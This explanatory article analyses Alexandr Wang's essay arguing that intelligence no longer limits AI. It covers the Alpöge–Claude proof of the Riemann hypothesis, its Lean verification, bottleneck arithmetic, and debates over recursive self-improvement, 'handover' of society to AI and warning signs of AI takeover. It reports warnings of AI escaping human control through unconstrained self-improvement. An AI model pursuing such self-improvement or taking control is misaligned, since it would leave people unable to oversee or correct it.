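# Alexandr Wang's argument that intelligence is no longer what limits AI

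## What did Wang write, and what prompted it?

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and the leader of its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, published an essay titled "Superintelligence is Arriving" on X on 22 November 2026. Most of the public reaction concerned his warning that people might lose control of AI. He bases this warning on the claim that AI no longer lacks the intelligence to surpass people in every field. He considers the remaining obstacles more practical and expects AI to overcome them.

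Wang is 29. Before joining Meta, he founded Scale AI, a data-labelling company that sells AI developers examples people have sorted or annotated for models to learn from. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put Wang at the centre of the company's AI effort in June 2025, when Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake. Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer.

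A competitor's announcement prompted the essay. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has been verified by the communities around Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Some journalists who covered Wang's essay the next day still described the proof as unchecked, which is out of date. Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. Mowshowitz notes that as late as July, the projected date of a solution on the forecasting site Metaculus was still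 in the 2040s.

### Superintelligence, agents and recursive self-improvement

Superintelligence means AI that greatly surpasses the best people in every field. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the dangers of AI, uses nearly the same definition and adds that it covers economic and military abilities as well as scientific ones. A model that outdoes every living mathematician but cannot run a laboratory or a company is not superintelligent, so a mathematical proof alone could not show that superintelligence is near. Wang also needs to explain what AI still lacks in other fields.

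An agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. If asked about a faulty program, a chatbot suggests a correction, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs it, and tries something else if the fault remains. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) dates the rise of agents to 2025, when products such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex became able to automate software tasks that had taken hours.

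Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes it as each generation of systems building the next. The idea is much older than today's models. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, connects it with I. J. Good, who envisioned an "intelligence explosion" in which AI improves itself faster the smarter it gets. Writing two days before Wang, Smith found that almost every discussion of AI safety he came across in San Francisco was about whether such an explosion was close and whether developers should deliberately slow down to prevent it.

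### From the proof to the remaining gaps

Wang called the proof "the beginning of a significant change", according to The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026), which carried a report by the Anadolu news agency. Sunil's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026) quotes Wang as ranking the proof above any human achievement in "sheer intellectual might". Wang also wrote that building an atomic bomb was "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof came about "with the help of an alien mind that we don't understand".

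The comparison with the bomb makes sense only if it is about how hard the thinking was. Building the bomb also required factories, rare materials and a test explosion, which no amount of cleverness could have replaced. Wang's sentence about the remaining gaps likewise depends on separating the thinking from everything else a project requires.

*'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Wang reaches this view, mostly in paraphrase. Wang dates the shift to December 2024, when models began to excel at the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. Less than two years separate that contest from the Riemann hypothesis. In the same period, he says, AI has nearly solved coding, and models have gained powerful abilities as agents and in breaking into and defending computer systems. He concludes that the "scientific and technical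 problems on capability progress are likely solved". The word "likely" is his own and one of the few hedges in the passages that reporters quote.

Wang's central claim is therefore that the gaps that remain before AI greatly surpasses humanity in every field are "no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how ...".

None of the press reports includes definitions of these terms, but their everyday meanings are fairly clear. Suppose a hospital asks an AI model to shorten the wait for surgery. Domain know-how is what the manager of the operating theatres knows but never wrote down, such as which surgeon always overruns and which ward has no free beds on a Friday. Plumbing is whatever connects the model to the job, such as a login to the booking system, access to patients' records and permission to move an appointment. A model that reasons very well could still fail without that access.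 Experimentation means running the new timetable for some weeks to learn whether waits get shorter, then adjusting it and running it again, because nobody can work out the result beforehand.

No report gives a definition of intelligence from Wang either. The meaning that best fits his sentence is the ability to reason through a hard problem once the needed facts and tools are available. News reports have called this "raw intelligence", a convenient phrase that comes from the reporters, not Wang.

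### How the reports differ

Several news agencies paraphrased the central sentence, and their versions do not all mean the same thing. *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026), a report by the Indian agency ANI in The New Indian Express, paraphrases Wang as saying that the barriers are "increasingly related to" specialised knowledge, experimentation and practical implementation "rather than raw intelligence". That wording suggests a trend in which reasoning ability still matters, but less each year. The sentence that Lichtenberg quotes excludes intelligence from the barriers altogether, which is a bolder claim and easier to refute.

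Anadolu's version, in The Express Tribune, is conditional: if AI can help solve a problem as hard as this one, the main constraints would be specialised knowledge, technical infrastructure and experimentation. The word "main" allows for other constraints. Many readers may take "technical infrastructure" to mean data centres and power stations, whereas people who work with software use "plumbing" to mean the unglamorous connections between systems.

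The sources also differ on how much Wang's conclusion depended on the proof being right. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, presents it as depending on verification that had yet to come, but Wang's quoted words, "that we have just witnessed", treat the discovery as already made. This difference matters little now that the proof has passed its checks, but the conflict between "no longer" and "increasingly" does matter. "No longer" is the wording to attribute to Wang, because Lichtenberg gives it in quotation marks and ANI's version is a paraphrase.

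### AI research, control and the "handover"

Wang then applies the claim to AI research, writing that the models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of ...". In Kanchwala's paraphrase, he considers such research far less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis. He expects models to become "clearly superhuman" at improving themselves and to speed up work in biology, weapons and economics, faster than people could understand or monitor.

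Wang's claim is narrower than it may seem. "Going to be" refers to the future, and "intelligent enough" refers only to intelligence. A model could be intelligent enough and still lack the know-how, infrastructure or experiments that AI research requires. The reports contain no date from Wang for superintelligence or for the automation of research. The only period he names is the coming year, when he says people's actions will have great consequences for the future world.

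Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", which that process might produce. Because the first doubt is about "fully unconstrained" self-improvement, it leaves open whether people could manage self-improvement that runs under limits. He stops short of calling control impossible, though he plainly means this as a serious warning.

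Wang then criticizes his own industry for "a particular form of lazy thinking" among AI developers, who assume that superintelligence is bound to come and that "the only problem to solve is how to do it safely". He responds, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

The word "handover" was already in dispute before Wang's essay. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI, which would then decide the direction of the species. Eleven days before Wang's essay, Teslo described a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He told her that he did not prefer to see people ruled by a benevolent AI, but could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrived. Teslo had been in San Francisco for three weeks and had already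 found this way of thinking common, though how common is uncertain. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of people in AI safety support a handover, but this is her own judgement, not a survey result. The dispute continued after Wang's essay appeared. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denied that he or his company supports handoverism, and Williams thinks the denial is inconsistent with what Anthropic's leaders have written.

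Wang wants technology that gives all people "greater agency and empowerment". He believes this is possible but thinks the whole industry will probably have to leave what he calls the "default path". Kanchwala points out that Wang does not say whether Meta is on that path.

### The reaction and Wang's own position

The post had more than 8 million views within half a day, and nearly all the argument was about control. Jon Favreau, once Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, urged elected officials to stop the laboratories, and the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings people needed. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a ban on superintelligence. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* that within hours lawmakers were quoting Wang to support a ban. Wang answered Favreau in a follow-up post: "What I am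 saying is this path is not inevitable." He cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months, and Zuckerberg's call for every laboratory, Meta included, to devote "the vast majority of compute" to serving people and customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. In the parts of the follow-up that reporters quoted, he did not mention the three remaining gaps.

Wang is an executive at Meta, which is trying to build the thing he warns about. The company expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure, and Lichtenberg notes that it has raised the lower figure at every quarterly report since January, when it was $115 billion. Also in January, Zuckerberg told investors to expect "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence". In an August essay he proposed to deliver superintelligence to everyone and complained that AI developers'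 talk was "filled with doom". Sunil adds that Zuckerberg has rejected Amodei's call for a worldwide slowdown, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has supported. The rule about computing power is therefore Meta's alternative to a pause. It would limit the share of computing that goes into self-improvement while letting the company keep building and selling AI. The only measure of that share in Wang's post, as Giella quotes it, is "vast majority".

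The claim about bottlenecks also bears on Wang's former company, which sells training data. If know-how is what models now lack, data from people who have it becomes more valuable, and Meta paid $14.3 billion for nearly half of the company. But the essay also gave new material to politicians who want to ban what Meta is building, and in it Wang praised a rival's model more highly than anything of Meta's that the reports mention. These interests partly conflict, and they are a poor guide to whether the claim is true. Outsiders can examine much of Wang's evidence for themselves. Anyone can read the proof, and independent researchers test models' coding and cyber abilities.

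## How does the argument get from one proof to every field?

The press reports quote Wang's claims separately, and none lays out the reasoning connecting them. Written out in order, the argument has seven steps, two of which are assumptions that Wang does not state in any quoted passage.

1. The Riemann hypothesis is the peak of intellectual difficulty. Wang says this when, as Sunil reports, he ranks the proof above all human achievements.
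2. AI proved it. Wang says this too, although his phrase "with the help of" leaves some credit for the mathematician.
3. Difficulty lies on one scale, so a mind that can do the hardest task can do easier ones. Wang does not state this.
4. Ability turns into useful work. Wang's evidence is the sequence from contest mathematics to coding, cyber capabilities and agents.
5. What AI still lacks is know-how, plumbing and experimentation. This is Wang's central claim.
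6. People, or AI itself, can supply those things soon. Wang does not state this either.
7. AI will therefore greatly surpass people in every field, AI research included. Wang states this conclusion.

Wang comes close to stating the missing assumptions. He ranks weapons engineering and number theory on one scale of difficulty when he calls the atomic bomb a homework problem compared with the Riemann hypothesis. He does the same with AI research when, in Kanchwala's paraphrase, he calls it far less demanding than the hypothesis. He comes closest to an assumption about timing when he says the scientific and technical problems of capability progress are "likely solved". He seems to mean that developers now know how to make AI more capable and only have to carry it out, but carrying out a known method can take decades.

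Kanchwala also reports a weaker conclusion, that AI will become the greatest contributor to progress across nearly every field. AI could do that without surpassing people at everything. For example, it might supply most of the new ideas in chemistry while chemists still ran the laboratories.

### Does difficulty lie on one scale?

Wang's argument only works if intellectual work has a single scale of difficulty, as weightlifting does. Anyone who can lift 200 kilograms can lift 100. Athletics as a whole has no such scale, since a champion weightlifter would lose a marathon to many amateurs.

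Chess is a reason for caution about this assumption. Many people once considered chess a summit of human intellect, but IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Today, a single leading model can write software, draft a contract and work on a theorem, and improvements in one of these abilities have often come with improvements in the others. The assumption is therefore more plausible now than in 1997, though still far from certain.

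Sola (2026), in *« La superintelligence arrive »*, rejects the step from one proof to every field outright. He argues that human activities cannot be ranked on a single scale of intellectual difficulty, and that success with a proof does not bring mastery of medicine, diplomacy or education. A computer can check a formal proof, whereas a health policy has to work with real bodies, institutions and conflicting values. Sola reads Wang's claim as a projection, plausible for some kinds of work and uncertain for others.

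Even within mathematics, AI's successes are uneven. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. The model solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) places at least three of the results at "Fields Medal level", after the best-known prize in mathematics. But the model made no progress on more than 3,600 other problems. It did better on the most prominent ones. The results cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank highest, a success rate of at least 18%, compared with about 9% overall.

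These figures could still fit a single scale. Nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is, and some of the 3,600 may be harder than any the model solved. OpenAI also used little computing on each result, an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. But if success is this uneven within one subject, it could easily be more uneven between mathematics and, say, diplomacy.

The argument could also do without a single scale if something else connected mathematics to other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, suggests such a connection in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". On this view, AI can become very good at even a hard task if someone can check the answer. A model can attempt a checkable task thousands of times, and its developers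 can train it on the attempts that succeed.

Yudkowsky includes "make AI better at making AI" among the things people can test. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. The uranium is not yet weapons-grade, but the same production line might get it there. His version of the argument applies fairly directly to AI research. It extends to diplomacy or teaching, where people disagree about what counts as a right answer, only if AI research first produces a system that can handle those fields. The claim about every field would then depend on self-improvement, and the proof would be only indirect evidence for that claim.

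The proof can also serve as a warning sign, whether or not it is at the top of any scale. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that he and many other computer scientists used to say that warning signs would come before an AI takeover. One such sign would be AI solving the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical questions that include the Riemann hypothesis. Twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed. Aaronson published this in September, two months before the Riemann proof, and already considered the predictions fulfilled.

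Solving a Millennium Problem is strong evidence of broad ability only if a machine that is weak at most other things would be unlikely to do it. Twenty years ago such a machine was hard to imagine. Training on checkable answers now offers a way to produce one, so the evidence is weaker than it would have been then. Aaronson objects to this kind of revision, complaining of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics dismiss each feat as soon as AI achieves it. His complaint is fair against sceptics who never say what would change their minds. But the argument about checkable answers at least leads to a prediction, that AI will lag longest where checking is slow or expensive.

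### From useful models to superhuman ones

A proof shows that a model can think through a problem, but an employer also needs to know whether the model can do a job. For that, Wang cites gains in coding, cyber capabilities and agents as evidence that models are becoming more useful across different areas of work, according to ANI's report in The New Indian Express.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judges that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "has the intelligence" but went backwards on many forms of usefulness, and he still mostly uses a Claude model. This is one user's opinion. It fits Wang's view that models lack something other than intelligence, but it also suggests that a smarter model will not automatically be more useful.

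Wang also expects AI to go well beyond human experts. Bensinger and colleagues support him by noting that once people have found a way to automate a mental task, computers have usually ended up doing it far better than people can. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. This pattern is a good reason to doubt that models will stop at the human level. It is much less useful for predicting how soon they will pass it, because a Go program can practise against itself millions of times inside a computer, without patients, a laboratory or anyone's permission.

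### Three readings of "no longer intelligence"

Wang's phrase could mean three things, and they differ in how much they support his conclusion.

Read most strictly, Wang's claim means that a smarter model would do no better than today's until someone supplied the know-how, the connections and the trials. He can hardly mean this, since he expects AI that makes itself smarter to have enormous consequences.

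A more natural reading is that today's models are already intelligent enough to surpass people, if given everything else they need. Mollick (2026) makes a similar but more modest claim in *The Overhang*. He writes that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are already good enough to transform large parts of the economy, and that they can reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". His claim leaves out many fields, though, and assumes that a competent person is guiding the models.

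The mildest reading is that **other inputs now limit progress more than intelligence does**. A smarter model would still help, but better access to data or faster trials would help more. ANI's paraphrase fits this reading because it includes the word "increasingly".

Wang's conclusion holds only if today's models are already intelligent enough. On the mildest reading, his claim could be true even if models still reasoned too poorly to outdo the best trial lawyers or materials scientists. Filling all three of the gaps he names would not make those models superintelligent.

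The argument would also work with a weaker claim, that intelligence will be sufficient by the time the other inputs arrive. Wang's phrase "going to be intelligent enough", which he uses about AI research, fits this claim, and it is easier to defend. But if models are not yet intelligent enough for a task, intelligence is still one of the things missing.

### Amdahl's law and a worked example

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits the result, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. Amdahl's law quantifies this effect, based on an argument that Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made in 1967 about computers with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the part of a job that can be split among them, and the rest soon takes up nearly all the time.

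Suppose a fraction *p* of a project's time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 days of thinking and 60 days of running trials and waiting for access to data and equipment. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, those 40 days shrink to 0.4, but the other 60 do not change. The project then takes 60.4 days, which is only about 1.7 times faster, and even instant thinking would not bring it below 60.

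Suppose better thinking also halves the other 60 days of work, because the team chooses more informative trials and skips those whose results it can predict. The project then takes 30.4 days, which is 3.3 times as fast as before. If those 60 days shrink tenfold instead, the project takes 6.4 days, or about 16 times as fast.

Most of that last gain comes from combining faster thought with less time spent on the other work. If thought stayed at its old speed, cutting the other work tenfold would leave 46 days, a gain of only 2.2 times. This helps Wang's case, because if models already reason very well, much of their ability is going to waste, and better infrastructure or faster trials could have a surprisingly large effect.

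The example also shows that intelligence can partly replace other inputs. Mollick describes a small case of this, in which he asked Fable 5.1 to reconstruct the writer Umberto Eco's library in 3D. The model could not find a floor plan, so it worked out the rooms from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two library catalogues. It then placed about 5,000 identifiable books among 27,000 shelf spaces. Reasoning only partly made up for the missing plan. The model labelled every book as certain, a guess or unknown, and drew fog over the bookcases that no camera had reached.

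The benefit of faster thinking also depends on how much of the work is thinking. If thinking took 95 of the 100 days, making it 100 times faster would make the whole project almost 17 times faster, even if nothing else improved. If it took only four days, the project would be only about 4% faster. Proving a theorem is nearly all thinking, so the speed of AI's progress in mathematics is a poor guide to fields where people spend most of their time on trials or waiting for permission.

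### How soon could the other inputs arrive?

Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, starts from a claim much like Wang's but reaches a very different conclusion. She expects regulation and slow clinical trials to hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI, and thinks that spending billions on faster laboratory research before those trials will not change this. Her other example is housing, which costs more than ever even though people have known how to build better homes for decades. She blames this on a lack of political will. If she is right, abundant intelligence could change these fields much less than AI developers expect.

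Wang's list leaves out political will. "Plumbing" can include permission to use a hospital's booking system, but the word would mean almost nothing if it also covered the consent of voters and regulators. When Teslo made her case over dinner to someone from an AI laboratory, they replied that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" and already beat professional debaters on several benchmarks. On this view, AI would supply the political will too, but that seems a large leap from a debating benchmark. Homeowners who oppose new building may understand the arguments for it and still vote to protect the value of their houses.

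A distinction from Williams (2026) helps show how much Teslo's examples weaken the argument. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams separates three predictions: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. He notes that each prediction combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go.

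Teslo's examples are mostly evidence against a fast transformation. An AI could know more medicine than any doctor and still have to wait years for a regulator to approve its drug. Her examples are evidence against superintelligence itself only where AI needs the results of slow trials to improve. Delay doesn't change where AI is heading, but it does weaken Wang's warning about the coming year, which depends on the missing inputs arriving soon.

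### Why would self-improvement matter if intelligence is not the limit?

Wang's claim that intelligence no longer limits AI appears to conflict with his fear of AI that makes itself more intelligent. The intelligence explosion that Smith describes also depends on extra intelligence continuing to help. It hardly would in the imaginary project, where making thought 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times would save less than nine more hours.

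Part of the tension disappears if "no longer intelligence" refers only to the level needed to overtake people. A model might already have reached that level and still gain a great deal from more intelligence. Wang's warning about control, as Giella quotes it, concerns a much higher level, a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

This does not explain why the extra intelligence would have large effects in fields where trials and access take most of the time. The best reply is that greater intelligence may supply the missing inputs faster. A smarter model might work out unwritten know-how from records, write the software that connects it to other systems, and learn more from each experiment. The project's length in days could then be written as

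40/*s* + 60/*s*ᵃ,

where *s* is again the speed-up in thought and *a* measures how far thought replaces the other inputs. When *a* is zero, thought replaces none of them. The second row of the table uses an *a* of about 0.15 and the third uses 0.5.

| Effect of faster thought on the other 60 days | Thought 100 times faster | Thought 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 days | 60.0 days |
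| Halves them with each hundredfold gain | 30.4 days | 21.3 days |
| Cuts them tenfold with each hundredfold gain | 6.4 days | 1.9 days |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Once thought is fast, further self-improvement barely speeds up the project in the first row but makes it more than three times faster in the last. Wang's fears about self-improvement depend on most fields being more like the last row than the first, and nothing that reporters quote from the essay argues for this.

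Intelligence also cannot replace some things. Sola points out that AI laboratories depend on energy, chips, relevant data, money and experiments that others can repeat, and he sees no proof that self-improvement could continue without limit. Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. If growing cells in a dish takes ten of the 60 days and cannot be skipped, the project can never become more than six times as fast, however clever the AI.

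The reply also weakens Wang's claim. If smarter AI would bring the know-how, connections and experimental results sooner, then a shortage of intelligence is part of the reason they are missing now. Wang can still say that other inputs limit progress more, or that today's models would surpass people if they had those inputs. But he cannot mean "no longer intelligence" literally and also expect self-improvement to change the world.

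## What does the proof of the Riemann hypothesis show about machine intelligence?

Wang relies on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis more than on any other evidence. How well it supports his argument depends on how much of the thinking Claude did, and on whether success in mathematics predicts success in other fields.

### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 become rarer as numbers get larger. Around a large number *n*, about one number in every ln *n* is prime on average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln *n* for every whole number from 2 to a million gives an estimate of 78,627 primes below a million. The true count is 78,498, so the estimate is too high by 129. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large such errors can be.

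Riemann studied these errors through the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to almost all complex numbers, which are points on a plane with a real and an imaginary coordinate. The points where it equals zero determine how far the primes deviate from their average rate. Some zeros, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on the vertical line where the real coordinate is 1/2. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this gives the tightest possible limit on the error in the count. The error must be less than about 550 for primes up to a million, and less than about 1.1 million for the roughly 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion.

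Few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis even before the proof, and hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow from it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Much of the interest in a proof was in the ideas it would contain. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that people prized the problem partly because a proof seemed sure to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas.

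### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

An earlier attempt had failed. In August, Claude produced a result about the zeta function that Anthropic describes as an unintended byproduct of asking it to settle the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said at the time that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

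OpenAI's model came closer in October, when it proved a weaker version known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The zeros in question all lie less than 1/2 away from the line, but nobody had ruled out zeros almost that far from it. By the day of Alpöge's announcement, AI had narrowed the distance to at most 3/8, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the October proof found hidden connections between old concepts and introduced no new ones. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told the magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already followed from this weaker one.

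Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, runs from OpenAI's release on 6 October to the proof on 16 November. Alpöge recognised that one of OpenAI's arguments was related to a method that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. The proof therefore built partly on work by a rival company's AI.

Stepanov's method proves a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers and the task is to count the solutions of an equation. It builds an extra polynomial that has every solution as a root many times over, just as (*x* − 3)¹⁰ has the root 3 ten times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a root ten times over, there are at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians differentiate the polynomial to prove that the roots repeat. The method fails at this step for ordinary primes,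 because whole numbers have no derivatives in the usual sense.

Alpöge says he set out to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right counterpart for whole numbers. After that, he says, Claude left him in awe. His main example involves theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. In a chain of them, each lift imitates some of the missing repetition. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain should be √*X* lifts long. For the primes up to a million, that means a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

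He also admits that he has little mastery of the functions this part of the proof depends on, and that he sometimes had to paraphrase Claude's summaries of it, so Claude did more than fill in the details of his plan. But Alpöge chose the problem, which he had hoped to work on since he was a student, and the analogy that led to the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concludes that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the same division of labour more generally, with people setting the agenda, supplying the first strategies and interpreting the results.

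Nearly all of this depends on Alpöge's word, and he works for the company that sells Claude. His account is specific, though, and he claims less credit than he might have.

People may also have been close to a proof without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 940-page draft of a different proof, but Mowshowitz reports that Masullo says it is far from ready and has many problems. If that proof turns out to be correct, Wang's ranking of Claude's proof above every human achievement will be harder to defend.

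### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released a formal proof in Lean, about 17.4 million lines long, rather than a conventional paper. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program called a kernel can check each one against a fixed set of logical rules. Readers can know the argument is correct without following it, as long as they trust the kernel and confirm that the theorem at the end is the one they care about.

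A proof assistant's kernel will accept a correct proof even if it proves the wrong statement. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI's October release did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed.

The volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, dealt with this problem the day after the announcement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in number theory had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted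 the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The volunteers also ran the checks on an inert copy, so that malicious code hidden in the files could not interfere.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second kernel accepted the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results that the final theorems depend on. Those theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. They also cover a generalised hypothesis, which describes the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

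On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a shorter version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition meant to be easier to read. Rubinstein reports that all six kernels accepted the compact edition the next day. The compact edition is about 230 times shorter than the original, which suggests that Claude first reached the result by a very wasteful route. But removing most of the waste took only five days, again with Claude's help.

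Understanding the proof is taking longer. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's note seemed to be the work of an insane person, and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from three AI models, but it depends on thirteen statements it does not prove outright. Williams says the original is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains ideas that will help in other areas. The proof could contain a new kind of mathematics or be an immense combination of known techniques. It is correct either way, but only a new kind of mathematics would show that AI can invent new concepts.

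The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the proof. According to Sola, its rules require suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

### From school contests to the Millennium Problems

The table shows the main steps Wang describes from the AIME to the proof, and how anyone could tell that the AI was right.

| Date | Task | Result | How people check the answer |
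|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AIME, a US school contest | OpenAI's o3 scored 96.7%; GPT-4o, from earlier that year, solved about 12% | Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 |
| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal | Experts mark written proofs |
| September 2026 | FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems | The best models reached 94%; o3 scored about 25% in December 2024 | A program compares answers |
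| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI's agents found a solution | A computer checks a formal proof |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude found a proof | A computer checks a formal proof |

The FrontierMath score for 2026 comes from Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), a review of AI forecasts. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, had predicted a score of 32% by the end of the year.

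Contest writers design questions with known answers that a clever student can find in a few hours, but an open problem may have no short solution. Williams dates the change to May 2026, when an OpenAI model became the first large language model to settle a fairly famous open problem, the unit distance conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed exactly six months later.

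The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium Problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a case of this under a smooth outside force. If every agent worked throughout, they did about a century of work in total. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, which needs no outside force.

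The scores and proofs support Wang's account of rapid progress. But they are all in mathematics, and in each case people could reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Why mathematics suits AI

AI researchers call mathematics a verifiable domain, meaning a field in which people can check an answer easily and reliably. This helps a great deal when a model searches for a proof. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of proving an intermediate result on each attempt. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The proof checker Lean can discard the failures automatically. Without a checker, the model would have 5,000 plausible arguments, about five of them correct, and no way to tell which were the correct ones.

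A fairly good checker is much less useful than a perfect one. If a checker accepts 1% of the bad arguments, about 50 of them pass along with the five good ones, so only one in eleven accepted arguments is correct. In fields where experts judge answers by reading them, a 1% error rate would be impressive.

Errors also build up over a long argument. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting 1,000 steps right in a row. If Lean checks every step, the model can repair a mistake before going on, and length becomes far less of a problem. Thousands of agents can also share their work, because each can rely on another's checked results without judging whether they are sound. A team of 10,000 people writing a legal strategy would have no such guarantee that each other's work was sound.

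Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. In mathematics, a program can check an answer or a proof and give the reward if it is correct, so developers can train on an enormous number of problems without paying anyone to mark them. In diplomacy, they would need human judges, who are slow and may reward an answer because it sounds good.

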